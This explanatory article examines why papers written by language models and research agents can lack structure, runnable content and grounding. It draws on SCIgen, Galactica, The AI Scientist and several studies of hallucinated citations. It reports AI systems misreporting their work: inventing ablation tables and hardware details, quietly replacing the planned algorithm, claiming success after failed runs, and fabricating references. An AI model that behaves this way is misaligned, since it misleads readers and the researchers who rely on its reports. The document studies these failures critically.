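# Paper-shaped text: why research papers written by language models can lack structure, executable content and grounding

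## What is paper-shaped text, and what does a real paper have that it lacks?

Paper-shaped text is text with the form of a research paper but without some or all of the work, data or sources that the form implies. It can have an abstract, a methods section, results to one decimal place and a bibliography, although the experiments never ran as described, nobody could repeat the method, or the cited works do not exist. The phrase is a description and not an established technical term. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have made such text cheap to produce. Here is an invented example of a results paragraph:

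> Across five random seeds, the proposed gating layer raised accuracy on LeafSort-40 from 81.2% to 84.6% (p < 0.01), with the largest gains on rare classes. Removing the gate lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, which confirms that the gate, not the added parameters, accounts for the improvement. This agrees with Harmon and Liddell (2021), who found that gating helps most when classes are unbalanced.

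Nobody ran an experiment to get these numbers. The LeafSort-40 dataset has no version number because it doesn't exist, and the article by Harmon and Liddell doesn't exist either. Still, a reader would find little to object to in the prose. The reported gain is modest, the five seeds (numbers that fix a program's random choices) suggest some care, and there is even an ablation, a run with one component removed to see what it contributes.

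### Structure, executable content and grounding

Structure is how the sections, claims, evidence and prior work in a paper support one another. Executable content is all the code, data, settings and instructions someone else would need to carry out the method. Grounding means that each claim rests on an identifiable source, dataset, experiment or proof. The invented paragraph lacks all three, but a text can also lack any one of them without lacking the others.

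Even if a lab had trained the network, published its code and data, and cited an article that exists, the middle sentence of the paragraph would still fail. Removing the gate also removes its parameters, so the comparison cannot show whether the gating or the extra parameters explain the result. To tell them apart, the lab would have needed to test a network of equal size without a gate. Someone who checked every number against the logs would not notice this flaw in the structure.

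Suppose the lab did run that fairer comparison and logged 84.6%, but the paper omits the learning rate, the dataset version and the split between training and test images, and the lab keeps its code private. The claim is true and the argument holds, but nobody outside the lab can carry out the method. Papers written by people often have this problem too, though someone who did the work can usually answer questions about it.

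A paper can lack grounding even if it looks exemplary otherwise. For example, its repository might have working code, full instructions and a sound design, while the paper reports a figure of 84.6% that no run of that code produced. Anyone who ran the code would probably find out. Executable content lets outsiders test whether a paper is grounded, but it does not make the paper grounded.

These definitions don't depend on intent or on who typed the words. Fraud requires a person who means to deceive. Such a person may well use paper-shaped text, but a model can also put an unmeasured number into a manuscript whose owner believes every line. Both cases involve fabrication, in the sense of reporting a result that no recorded work produced. An honest error has work behind it. If a student had trained the network with two mislabelled classes, the 84.6% would be wrong, but someone could find the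 mistake by checking the log and the label file. A researcher who ran the experiment and asked a model to smooth the English also has a real paper, though this distinction is blurry in practice because a model that changes "suggests" to "confirms" has strengthened the claim without new evidence.

Several other terms overlap with "paper-shaped text". "AI slop" is an informal term for low-quality machine output of any kind, including images. Oh and colleagues (2026) use the narrower term "scientific slop" for recurring breaks in the reasoning that connects the parts of a paper, which is mostly a matter of structure. "Hallucination" usually means fluent model output that is false or unsupported, so it concerns grounding. *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024), a preprint on an automated research system, applies the word to invented hardware, an invented plot and, in rare cases, entire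 invented results.

### From SCIgen to Galactica

Programs could write paper-shaped text long before language models were good. In 2005 Jeremy Stribling, Dan Aguayo and Max Krohn, students at MIT, spent a week or two building SCIgen, which generates random computer-science papers complete with graphs, figures and citations. It uses a context-free grammar, a list of hand-written rules that each replace a placeholder with one of several phrases, regardless of the surrounding text. A rule for a sentence might produce "we show that THING is ADJECTIVE", and other rules then replace those placeholders with jargon such as "Byzantine fault tolerance". The students wrote on the project's page, MIT CSAIL's *SCIgen*, that their aim was "to maximize amusement, rather than coherence".

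Three MIT students sent two papers generated by their program, SCIgen, to WMSCI 2005, a conference they suspected of having very low standards. The organisers accepted one. According to MIT News' *How three MIT students fooled the world of scientific journals*, they accepted it as a non-reviewed paper, so the prank is weak evidence about what reviewers can spot.

Better evidence came later, when Cyril Labbé, a computer scientist in Grenoble, catalogued more than 120 SCIgen papers in over 30 conference proceedings from 2008 to 2013. The publishers Springer and IEEE were removing them in February 2014, according to *Publishers Withdraw More than 120 Gibberish Science and Engineering Papers*, a Nature article reprinted in Scientific American. Springer confirmed that its proceedings had been peer reviewed. Labbé did not know why anyone had submitted the papers or whether the named authors knew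 about them. He said the papers were easy to find because SCIgen uses a characteristic vocabulary that software can search for.

Cabanac and Labbé (2021), in *Prevalence of nonsensical algorithmically generated papers in the scientific literature*, found 243 SCIgen papers from 19 publishers, which they estimated at about 75 per million papers in information and computing sciences. Publishers had formally retracted 12 and silently removed 34. The other 197 were still available without any warning, and some were for sale. Cabanac and Labbé also found that people had edited the bibliographies to insert genuine references, apparently to raise citation counts, though no claim in the papers depends on them. A check that only confirms that each cited work exists would therefore pass a nonsense paper.

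A reader who knows the subject can tell that SCIgen's sentences make no sense, but Galactica's often seemed sound, at least at first. Meta released Galactica, a language model, in November 2022 as a tool for scientists. *Galactica* (2022) stresses that the model was trained on a large, curated body of scientific knowledge instead of an unfiltered crawl of the web. This seems to have helped on some tests. The largest version scored 20.4% on MATH, a set of competition problems, while Google's PaLM, a model more than four times its size, scored 8.8%.

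Galactica's public demo lasted three days. Two researchers who tried it on their own fields wrote in The Conversation that it used all the right buzzwords but got the details wrong, for instance by mixing up related algorithms. Only a reader who was already an expert could catch such errors. A year later Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice-president of AI research, told VentureBeat that the company had withdrawn the demo so that people "were not misled into using it", and that nobody had meant it for writing papers. She added that Galactica hallucinated less than other models of its day because it was trained on scientific text. VentureBeat printed no measurement to support this, but even if she is right, training on real papers did not ground the output.

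### What a language model does, and what a research agent adds

Galactica and its successors write one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. The model reads the text so far and computes how probable each possible next token is. In symbols this is

$$p(x_t \mid x_{<t}; \theta),$$

the probability of the token $x_t$ at position $t$ given all the tokens before it, where $\theta$ stands for the numbers inside the model that training has set. The program draws a token from this distribution, appends it and starts again.

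After the words "raised accuracy on LeafSort-40 from 81.2% to" in the invented paragraph, the model is likely to write a number a few points higher, because papers mostly report gains. 84.6% is about as plausible as 83.9%. If the preceding text includes a log with the measured value, the model will probably copy it. Without a log, the model does the same calculation and still produces a number.

A research agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop to plan, code, run experiments and write a paper. The model writes a command or script, an ordinary program runs it, and the output is added to the text the model reads before writing its next step. The loop leaves behind artifacts: code, logs, data and result files. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026), a survey of such systems, requires that the system, rather than a person, choose the next action in at least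 one stage of research.

An agent's 84.6% may or may not come from a real run. Ding and colleagues point out that a system that produces a manuscript may have compared its method with a weak baseline, cited a work that does not exist, or picked one good result out of many attempts. Of the 24 runnable systems they examined, 83% came with code, but only 38% came with the seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. The sample is small and covers only public systems, and they call their rates directional, though the coders who classified the systems agreed more on what had been released than on harder questions such as autonomy.

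### The AI Scientist, step by step

The AI Scientist is a research agent that takes a project from idea to reviewed manuscript. Sakana AI built it with researchers at Oxford and the University of British Columbia. They released a preprint in August 2024, and the journal version, Lu, Lu and colleagues' *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, appeared in Nature in March 2026. The 2024 system ran on models such as Claude Sonnet 3.5 and GPT-4o and needed a template, a small working experiment written by people. The journal version adds a template-free mode that writes its own starting code, using OpenAI's o3 for ideas and Claude Sonnet 4 for programming. Newer models have since replaced all of these. The developers describe most of the failures below fairly openly in the 2024 preprint, and outside researchers have since evaluated the system.

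It first asks the model for ideas, each with a hypothesis, an experimental plan and the model's own scores for interest, novelty and feasibility. It then searches Semantic Scholar, a database of papers, and drops any idea that looks too much like published work. With Claude Sonnet 3.5, 49 of the 51 ideas about diffusion models, a family of generative models best known for making images, passed this check, and Lu and colleagues observed a tendency to overrate ideas. If the finished manuscript calls its method new, the claim rests on that search. In the template-free mode, an idea resembles the abstract of a paper, so the expected outcome is written down before any experiment is run.

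Aider, a coding assistant built on a language model, then edits the template's code. If a run crashes, Aider gets the error message and can try up to four more times. Crashes are fairly harmless because they mostly result in no paper. Of GPT-4o's 51 diffusion ideas, 16 became finished manuscripts.

It is worse when code runs but doesn't do what the manuscript describes. In one generated paper that Lu and colleagues examined closely, "Adaptive Dual-Scale Denoising", one branch of a network was supposed to work on an enlarged version of the input, but the code expanded the input from two dimensions to four and then used only the first two. In another paper, on writing styles, the style labels used in training appear to have been random at every step, and the manuscript did not explain where they came from. That method did well in its tests, possibly just because it added parameters, which is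 the same problem as in the invented paragraph about the gate.

The 2024 system runs up to five experiments per idea, and after each one the model writes notes in the style of a lab journal. The template-free mode instead searches a branching tree of experiments. Each node holds a script with its results and plots, and at the end of every stage a language model picks the most promising node to continue from. The tree includes repeat runs with different seeds, which is an improvement. But because the process keeps the best of many attempts, readers need to know how many there were, and the manuscript may not include that number. Results from genuine runs can also mislead. In some ideas for text-prediction models, information about future tokens leaked into the input and inflated the scores.

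The system writes a script to plot its figures. The 2024 version could not read images, so it wrote about its plots from notes on what each one contained. One of its manuscripts, on grokking (a network's sudden late improvement on data it has not trained on), included a plot that the model had made up. The journal version sends each plot to a model that can read images, which looks for unclear labels or missing legends and later compares the figure with its caption. A clearly labelled plot that matches its caption could still pass these checks if it showed the wrong run.

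The model then writes the paper by filling in a template from introduction to conclusion. The template's section headings are set before there is any idea to put under them, and the model is told to use only real results from its notes. It often followed this instruction: in the dual-scale paper, the main results matched the logs exactly, including the rounding. But the same paper said that a job ran on V100 graphics processors when it had run on H100s. The system had no way of knowing the hardware, but a setup section normally names it. The paper also reported a change from 0.090 to 0.093 correctly but drew the wrong conclusion from it, calling it a "3.3% improvement" on a measure where lower is better.

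The clearest example of a paper reporting work that had not been done came from an early version of the writing prompt, which told the system always to include confidence intervals and ablation studies. These required extra runs, which took computing time, and the system did not always do them. Sometimes it made up an entire ablations table instead. Lu and colleagues say this was rare but give no count. They report that they resolved it by telling the system to include only results it had directly observed, but that it still frequently invented details nobody had provided, such as the hardware.

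Most citations are added after the prose is written. In the 2024 version, the model drafts the body without any, then has 20 rounds to search Semantic Scholar for works to insert. The works ought to exist, since their entries come from a database. They are less certain to support the sentences that cite them, because the system looks for sources to fit text it has already written. The 2026 article still lists inaccurate citations among the common failures, along with incorrect implementations of the main idea.

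At the end, an automated reviewer, itself a language model, reads the PDF, scores it by the NeurIPS conference guidelines and recommends acceptance or rejection. Lu and colleagues rely on these scores for one of their larger claims, that the system's papers get better as the underlying models do. But the scores only reflect how another model grades the manuscripts, and it sees only the PDF, where an invented ablations table looks like any other table. Before the team submitted three manuscripts to a 2025 workshop, where one scored above the acceptance threshold, its members went through the outputs by hand and checked, among other things, whether the code implemented the idea. They needed the artifacts for that, just as they had needed the logs to vouch for the results of the dual-scale paper.

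## Why does a language model write the paper without the work behind it?

Ablations tables like the one The AI Scientist invented are standard in machine-learning papers, so a language model's training data includes a great many of them. But the scores in any one table mostly appear in a single paper, and the scores from an experiment nobody ran appear nowhere. A model can therefore learn the form of a paper very well and still have almost no basis for filling in the particulars. Computer scientists have proved a version of this, but the proof depends on certain conditions. The evidence for the other proposed causes consists of case studies, one large experiment and some guesswork.

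### Facts that appear only once

A base model is a language model after the first stage of training, which fits it to a large body of text. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that such a model will produce errors even if that text contains none.

The proof relates writing to a test of separating true statements from an equal number of plausible false ones chosen at random. Any language model can attempt this test by accepting statements to which it gives more than a certain probability and rejecting the rest. A model that hardly ever wrote falsehoods would do well. But no method can do well if the answers are missing from the training data and follow no pattern, so the model will write falsehoods on those subjects.

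Their standard example is birthdays. Einstein's appears in countless documents, while a less famous person's may appear only in one obituary. For arbitrary facts like these, they show that with probability at least 99%

$$e \;\ge\; s - \frac{2}{W} - \frac{6\ln N + 35}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta.$$

Here $e$ is the model's error rate and $N$ is the number of training examples. The singleton rate, $s$, is the share of those examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer. $W$ is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, and $\delta$ measures how badly calibrated the model is. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance. The first stage of training pushes $\delta$ towards zero, because a model with a large $\delta$ could improve its training score just by rescaling its probabilities.

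The singleton rate matters because of a statistical estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the sightings in a naturalist's notebook are of species she has seen only once, roughly a fifth of her next sightings will probably be of species new to her. Similarly, the facts that occur once in the training data indicate how many others are missing from it.

Suppose the training data contains 100 million statements of birthdays, and 20% of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. Each person has 364 possible wrong dates, so the second term subtracts about half a percentage point from that 20%. The third subtracts about one and a half. A perfectly calibrated model would then give a wrong date at least 18% of the time. With only 10,000 statements, the third term would be 90 percentage points, which would make the bound negative and therefore uninformative.

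The theorem assumes that the right answers are random and unrelated, that there is only one way to write each fact, and that users' questions follow the same distribution as the training data. Kalai and colleagues expect errors to be even more common where the last two assumptions fail. But the theorem also requires the model to be calibrated, and the result doesn't hold without that. For example, a program that looked up a fixed set of answers and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. The models people use have had further training, which in GPT-4's case made calibration worse, so the theorem doesn't show that they must hallucinate.

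It also doesn't explain invented references very well. Kalai and Vempala (2023), who proved an earlier version of the bound in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, noted that few articles are singletons, since a published article usually appears on its authors' CVs, on institutional pages and in several indexes. They suggested that limited capacity might be the cause instead, because a model's parameters have to encode a lot besides article titles. *Innovation* (2026) also notes that the basic form of the earlier bound becomes vacuous once the training corpus is too large relative to the pool of unseen statements, unless one adds an assumption about those statements' probabilities.

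Later measurements seem to fit that suggestion better. *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025) tested GPT-4.1 on computer science and found that its references were more accurate for papers with more citations. The model reproduced the details almost word for word only for papers with more than roughly 1,000 citations. If the errors came only from articles that appear once, references to a paper with fifty citations should have been accurate. Fabrication is also too common to blame on obscure articles alone. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reports that LLMs fabricated between 11.4% and 56.8% of references, depending on the model.

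The theorem assumes that every question has a correct answer, so it does not cover made-up experimental results. A network that nobody trained has no correct accuracy. The only honest continuation is to state that there is no result, and papers rarely contain such statements. Kalai and Vempala observe in a footnote that a model is unlikely to break off with an admission of ignorance if its training text has no such retractions. This reasonably extends to results sections, where a number nearly always follows "raised accuracy to", but that is an inference, not part of the proof.

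### Exams that reward a guess

Further training could in principle teach a model to answer "I don't know" when it lacks the answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's guess has a 30% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.3 points on average and abstaining earns none. Under this scoring, abstaining never has a higher expected score than guessing, however small the chance of being right.

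They propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in the question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a mistake. With $t = 0.9$ the penalty is 9 points, so a guess at 30% confidence has an expected score of $0.3 - 0.7 \times 9 = -6$. Saying "I don't know" is then better because it scores zero. An answer that is 95% likely to be right still has a positive expected score of 0.5.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, could give some, although its rubric might still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer containing a hallucination. They also asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

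The arithmetic is correct, but it only shows what a model would do if training had optimised it for these scores. Kalai and colleagues offer an argument and a survey of benchmarks, but to show that the scoring causes the guessing, someone would have to train the same model under both rules and compare the results. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) cites earlier work for the related view that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model further to give answers people prefer, penalises "I don't know" and rewards confident, well-formed replies.

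### Templates with slots to fill

Sometimes the output format gives the model no way to say "I don't know". In the GPT-4.1 study, the researchers told the model to return references as structured data with no explanation. They acknowledge that this effectively removed the option to decline, and that such constraints encourage plausible but non-existent entries.

A paper template does something similar on a larger scale, with a heading for every part a paper is supposed to have. The AI Scientist's developers came close to testing this when they changed the writing prompt that had led to invented ablation studies. Without counts from before and after the change, the size of the effect is unknown. This is still better evidence than most, because they changed the instructions and saw the output change.

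Automated reviewers may also encourage invented results. Suppose a system writes two drafts of a paper. One states that there was no time for an ablation study, and the other includes an invented one. A reviewer that sees only the PDF may well score the second higher, since the first has an acknowledged weakness. Any procedure that keeps the higher-scoring draft, or trains the writing model on the scores, will then favour the invented study, even if no one intends it to.

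Beneventano, Neumarker and colleagues (2026) distinguish critique from verification in *Agent Systems for Academic Research Automation*, a survey by researchers at MIT and elsewhere. A critic can notice that a claim seems unsupported or contradicts another section, but nobody can establish from the draft alone that an experiment ran correctly. The researchers argue that if a system treats criticism as verification, the prose gets more polished without any change in whether the central claims are true. They call this self-confirming criticism. The problem follows fairly directly from what a reviewer can see, but how much fabrication it produces in practice is still conjecture.

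### Losing track during a long run

In the cases so far, the model lacked information or had a reason to hide the gap. A research agent can also do real work and then describe it wrongly. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) describe four attempts to take a machine-learning idea from conception to paper with little human help. Six agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro handled the ideas, hypotheses, plans, evaluation, revisions and outline. Claude Code, a coding agent, used Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 to run the experiments and write the text. Newer models have since replaced all three.

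Three of the four attempts failed, one during execution and two at evaluation. The fourth produced a paper on why one method for detecting jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) fails. Agents4Science 2025, an experimental conference that required AI systems as first authors, accepted 48 of 254 valid submissions, including this paper. Its code also passed the organisers' audit.

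Trehan and Chopra identify six failure modes. The one most relevant to paper-shaped text is what they call implementation drift. In one project, the agent was supposed to combine an existing model of a simulated environment with a planner that searches a tree of possible actions. When only 1% of the training steps had finished and the run was hitting its limits, the agent rewrote the script to use a simpler, standard method. It described the change as "vastly more efficient". That project never became a paper. If it had, and the writing agent had worked from the original plan, the methods section would have described an algorithm that the code didn't contain.

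The agents also lost track of earlier decisions. The coding agent made up new hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) instead of looking up the ones in the plan. During writing, the agent relied on recent files and neglected the original idea and hypotheses, so the draft lost its structure and read like a list of experiments with no motivation, even if every number was right. A third failure mode was bias towards the training data. One agent had instructions to search for the latest version of a software library but installed the familiar old one.

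The agents also showed "overexcitement", announcing success after experiments that had plainly failed and calling the work "first ever" in drafts. Trehan and Chopra traced some of this to the agents evaluating results from summaries written by the coding stage instead of from the raw logs. Once the coding stage reports a failed run as a success, every later stage starts from that error. Trehan and Chopra suspect that reinforcement learning from human feedback causes the optimism, because it rewards agreeable answers, but they didn't test this.

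The last two failure modes are insufficient domain knowledge and weak scientific taste. One system tested its hypothesis even though its baseline performed 95% below established benchmarks, which made any comparison with it meaningless. Another project used a single random seed. Even in the successful project, degenerate output went unnoticed until a person stepped in.

This was a case study of four ideas, so we can't infer from it how often these failures occur. The work was also not fully autonomous, since people stopped most of the failed experiments and edited the accepted paper with Claude Code in two rounds, the second to tone down overoptimistic claims. The study does show that an agent can have the correct plan and log in its files and still write something that doesn't match them.

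### Evidence gathered and then ignored

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara et al., 2026) reports a much larger study of this, with more than 25,000 agent runs on tasks from eight scientific domains. Some tasks, such as simulating how a material melts, have a known procedure. Others, such as identifying the metal ions in an unknown solution, require the agent to form a hypothesis and choose the next test.

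They tested three models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model GPT-OSS-120B), each in two scaffolds. A scaffold is the program around the model that formats its prompts, passes on its tool calls and returns the results. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then labelled each step in a sample of runs by type, such as hypothesis, test or evidence, and marked how the steps depended on each other. The sample covered 619 tasks, according to Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* Using one of the models under study as the labeller is a little uncomfortable, but its labels agreed with those of human experts 95.7% of the time on 25 runs.

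In 68% of the labelled runs, the agent gathered a result and went on without using it. In 53%, it stated a hypothesis that it never tested. The agent revised a belief because evidence contradicted it in only 26% of runs, and several independent tests supported one conclusion in 7%.

The 68% figure probably overstates the problem. According to Science News, a run counts if the agent ignored evidence at least once. The rate was highest (82%) in tasks with a known procedure, where the agents did best, and was 60% in tasks that depend on hypotheses. A routine result sometimes needs no response, and an agent whose first guess is right has nothing to revise. The untested hypotheses are more worrying for a paper's readers, and they were more common (63%) in the tasks where testing matters most.

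An agent can also get the right answer through faulty reasoning. *Position: Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, from the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference, describes 28 attempts by coding agents to rediscover a known way of identifying particles in a physics simulation. In 4 of 20 attempts with the main model and 4 of 8 with two other models, the agent reached a result that looked right, but its reasoning failed when conditions changed. A paper based on such an attempt might report its numbers correctly and still explain them incorrectly.

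Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that scaffold engineering alone cannot repair the faults they found, and that models need training on the reasoning itself. Their main evidence is a statistical model of which runs succeeded, in which the choice of scaffold accounted for 1.5% of the explained variance. They attribute 41.4% to the base model in the abstract, but in the body of the paper they attribute that figure more narrowly to reasoning ability, which they estimated from separate sets of questions.

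But the 1.5% figure is for the difference between two particular scaffolds. One had the model write its reasoning and tool calls in a single stream of text, and the other used a structured interface for the tool calls. Neither required the agent to run a test before stating a conclusion, or rejected numbers that weren't in the logs. Their similar performance is weak evidence of how a very different scaffold would perform.

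They also tried a more drastic intervention, replaying steps from an earlier successful run so that the agent began a new attempt partway through a working solution. In the procedural tasks, one or two replayed steps raised the success rate above normal. In the tasks that required hypotheses or long-range planning, agents improved only when they received nearly the whole solution. This is decent evidence that a good start doesn't teach these models to investigate. But the experiment doesn't test a scaffold that enforces rules, because the agent could still ignore its evidence for the rest of the run.

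The results therefore support the narrower claim that, with these three models, neither of two common scaffolds made much difference, and examples of good work helped mostly with routine tasks. A stricter scaffold might not improve an agent's reasoning, but it could keep unsupported numbers out of the manuscript, which is much easier.

### Do language models only model word forms?

Some researchers think this was predictable. *How should the advent of large language models affect the practice of science?* (Binz, Alaniz and colleagues, 2023) presents the views of four groups of scientists. One group, Emily Bender, Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West, argued that language models capture how word forms are distributed in text, not the information a person would get from reading it. In their view, a model's output is neither ideas nor data. They wrote that a literature review by a language model gets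 the order backwards, because the model first produces a claim and then predicts which citations might go with it. The AI Scientist of 2024 worked in much this order.

Eric Schulz and colleagues replied in the same article that language models are more like knowledgeable research assistants. People also make errors, plagiarise and fabricate, and science already has rules for checking their work. This comparison is weak because a supervisor can ask an assistant what happened in the lab, while a model with no record of an experiment can only generate more text in reply.

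The objection applies only in part to research agents, which can search the literature and run code. Once a program has printed 84.6%, the model can copy that number from the text it reads without any deep understanding. Binz and colleagues quote the mathematician Terence Tao, who predicted in 2023 that the AI of 2026 would be a trustworthy co-author when combined with search, proof checkers and mathematical software.

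An agent may ignore evidence it has access to, as agents did with results in the study by Ríos-García and colleagues. Kalai and colleagues point out that search doesn't remove the incentive to guess either, because a guess still has the higher expected score when the search finds nothing and the test gives no credit for abstaining.

Whether models reason at all is still disputed. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes research from the Santa Fe Institute in which models solved visual puzzles using surface shortcuts, and work by Google DeepMind and Tao that used AI to rediscover or improve solutions to 67 mathematical problems. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) argues that sustained success of this kind would suggest that sophisticated scientific reasoning can emerge from systems grounded mainly in language.

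The dispute over whether language models reason or only model word forms matters less for the reliability of a paper's results than for its structure. A system that models only word forms can still report a result correctly if it copies it from the log, and reasoning can't establish the accuracy of a network that nobody trained. Structure depends more on reasoning because the writer has to judge whether an experiment supports the conclusion.

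### Closure failure

A paper can be misleading even if every statement in it is accurate. Beneventano and colleagues use the term "closure failure" for a document that looks scientifically resolved, but in which the system "resolves scientific uncertainty linguistically before science resolves it materially". The term is broader than hallucination because it also covers documents with no invented numbers or references.

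Suppose an agent tests a new training method on two small datasets. It records the results correctly, cites real papers and notes in its log that a third dataset gave mixed results. In the paper, it claims in the abstract that the method "improves generalisation" and recommends it for medical imaging in the discussion, but it leaves out the mixed result. Someone could check every number and reference in the paper and find nothing wrong, because the mistake is in the connection between the results and the abstract, where the mixed result should have weakened the claim.

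Beneventano and colleagues think language models write papers without the work behind them because systems check papers piece by piece. One tool confirms that the code runs and another that a citation supports its sentence, but if a limitation is discovered late in the project, nothing ensures that the claims it affects are revised. Putting the whole paper into a model's context lets the model read all the text, but it doesn't record which claims depend on which results.

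The risk that a language model will finish a paper before its claims have been properly tested probably varies by field, and is greater where the decisive test is harder to reach. In formal mathematics, a proof assistant, a program that checks each logical step, can settle a claim once someone has translated it into the right language. In machine learning, an agent can rerun the code. A simulator or laboratory instrument gives only indirect evidence about the wider claim, and in medicine the decisive test may be a clinical trial that takes place long after the agent has finished writing.

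Beneventano and colleagues also warn that better models could make the problem worse if their writing improves faster than the means of checking it. Such models might invent fewer citations but be better at turning partial evidence into finished prose. This conjecture is untested, as the survey does not measure closure failure across generations of models.

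## Do the cited sources exist, and do they say what the paper claims?

The invented paragraph about LeafSort-40 cites an article by Harmon and Liddell that doesn't exist. A reference to a nonexistent source is a hallucinated citation if a language model produced it. This fault gets most of the attention because it is the easiest to count.

Even if Harmon and Liddell's article existed, the reference could give the wrong co-author or year, though a patient reader would probably still find the article. Or the reference could be accurate, but the article could contradict the sentence that cites it, for example by reporting that gating made no difference when classes were unbalanced. Or the paper could cite the article after "neural networks have many applications", a claim that doesn't depend on the article's findings. The genuine references that people inserted into SCIgen papers were of this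 last kind.

Auditors disagree about which errors make a reference count as invented. *CiteAudit* (2026), a benchmark for tools that check references, ignores missing page numbers and odd capitalisation as long as a reader can still identify the work. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looks only for titles that don't exist. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) also counts real titles with substantially wrong authors, and the company GPTZero includes first names guessed from initials. This makes their percentages hard to compare. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) compared a range of checkers and found that even which one performed best depended on the definition.

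### How a checker resolves a reference

A checker first splits the bibliography into entries and each entry into authors, title, venue and year. Many checkers then look up the DOI, a permanent identifier registered for a publication. This is quick, but in tests by Kim and colleagues, a checker that used DOI lookup alone caught only 22% of false references. More than half of the genuine references had no DOI, and a model can attach a real DOI to a made-up title.

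The next step is to search for the title. *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild* describes how Zhao and colleagues searched a combined index of Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, another open database of papers, and retrieved the 20 most similar titles for each reference. Their program accepted a title that differed by no more than three single-character edits, with looser rules for long or truncated titles. This matched 95.1% of references.

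GPT-4o-mini then removed entries that weren't academic works, such as news articles, and extracted the garbled titles again, which left 1.54% unmatched. They searched Google Scholar for these. Google Scholar also lists works that appear only in other papers' bibliographies, and these can include hallucinated citations. They therefore accepted a match only if Google Scholar had a record of the paper itself or at least three mentions of it.

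Many of the references left over at this point are real. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) separates broken DOIs and entries that the software probably misread from entries that resemble no known work. Even some entries in the last group may be real but badly indexed, so a person has to search for them. For example, Zhao and colleagues found unmatched references to non-English journals where someone had translated the title. In *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing-education papers, researchers started with 464 suspicious references. They counted a reference as hallucinated only if repeated manual searches found no valid record of the work and some of the reference's details were verifiably fabricated.

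A language model checking references may treat a missing database entry as proof that the reference was invented. Kim and colleagues allowed GPT-5.1 up to five database lookups per reference. It caught 97% of the false references but also flagged 48% of the genuine ones. This happened because every database lacks some real papers, and the model tended to flag a reference as soon as one lookup found nothing. Without lookups, it caught 84% of the false references and flagged 41% of the genuine ones.

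Suppose a conference has 1,000 references to check and 20 are false, a rate that Kim and colleagues consider realistic. GPT-5.1 with lookups would flag about 19 of the false ones and 468 of the 980 genuine ones, so only 4% of its flags would be right. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly flagged 5% of genuine references but missed more than half of the false ones, so about 16% of its flags would be right.

Kim and colleagues got much better results by checking references with their own rule-based program first and passing only the uncertain ones to a language model. This caught 99% of false references and wrongly flagged about 4% of genuine ones. They treat these results as an upper bound on performance because they developed the program alongside the benchmark, and most of the benchmark's false references are synthetic.

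### The audit of 111 million references

Zhao and colleagues applied their checker to 2.5 million papers from January 2020 onwards. The papers came from three preprint servers (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and a 10% sample of recent peer-reviewed articles in PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical research. The team released the results in May 2026.

The audit doesn't decide whether any particular reference is fake. Some references were already unmatched before ChatGPT because of obscure venues and parsing errors, and the audit attributes only the increase since then to hallucination. To estimate it, they fitted the regression

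$$U_{ict} = \alpha + \sum_{t \neq t_0} \epsilon_t\,\mathbb{1}\{T=t\} + \gamma_c + \eta_{ict}.$$

Here $U_{ict}$ is 1 if reference $i$, to venue $c$ in month $t$, is unmatched and 0 otherwise. The constant $\gamma_c$ accounts for venues whose references are always hard to match, $\eta_{ict}$ is the leftover error, and $t_0$ is November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. The term $\epsilon_t$ is the excess rate of unmatched references in month $t$. Multiplying it by the number of references that month gives the number of hallucinated references.

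For example, if 0.3% of references were unmatched in November 2022 and 0.7% are now, with no change in the mix of venues, the excess is 0.4 percentage points, so about four in seven of the references unmatched now would be hallucinated. The method doesn't identify which ones. As a check, students searched by hand for 100 unmatched references from each collection. The share they judged not to exist agreed with the estimates within the margin of error.

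| Collection | References | Hallucinated, August 2025 | Last author's papers before 2023, compared with similar papers' authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 44.1 million | 0.39% | 62% fewer |
| bioRxiv | 21.2 million | 0.21% | 63% fewer |
| SSRN | 26.8 million | 1.91% | 73% fewer |
| PubMed Central (sample) | 19.2 million | 0.27% | 27% fewer |

Zhao and colleagues estimate that there were 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025, but this number is much less certain than its six digits suggest. Their data stop in August, so they projected the remaining months from a fitted exponential curve. PubMed Central contributes 8,140 of the roughly 12,700 estimated for August. That figure must have been scaled up from the sample, since 0.27% of the sample's own references would be about a tenth of it. The estimate also leaves out real titles with invented authors, and Zhao and colleagues think the true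 number is very likely higher.

Their evidence that language models caused the increase is circumstantial but fairly strong. The increase appeared in four collections with different fields and formats. Across arXiv's subfields, the hallucination rate was higher where abstracts showed more signs of AI writing (a correlation of 0.44). Recent works that the databases hadn't indexed yet could explain part of the increase, but the students' searches should have found most of those.

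The steepest growth began in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Zhao and colleagues suggest that assistants began to search the web and compile citations automatically at that time.

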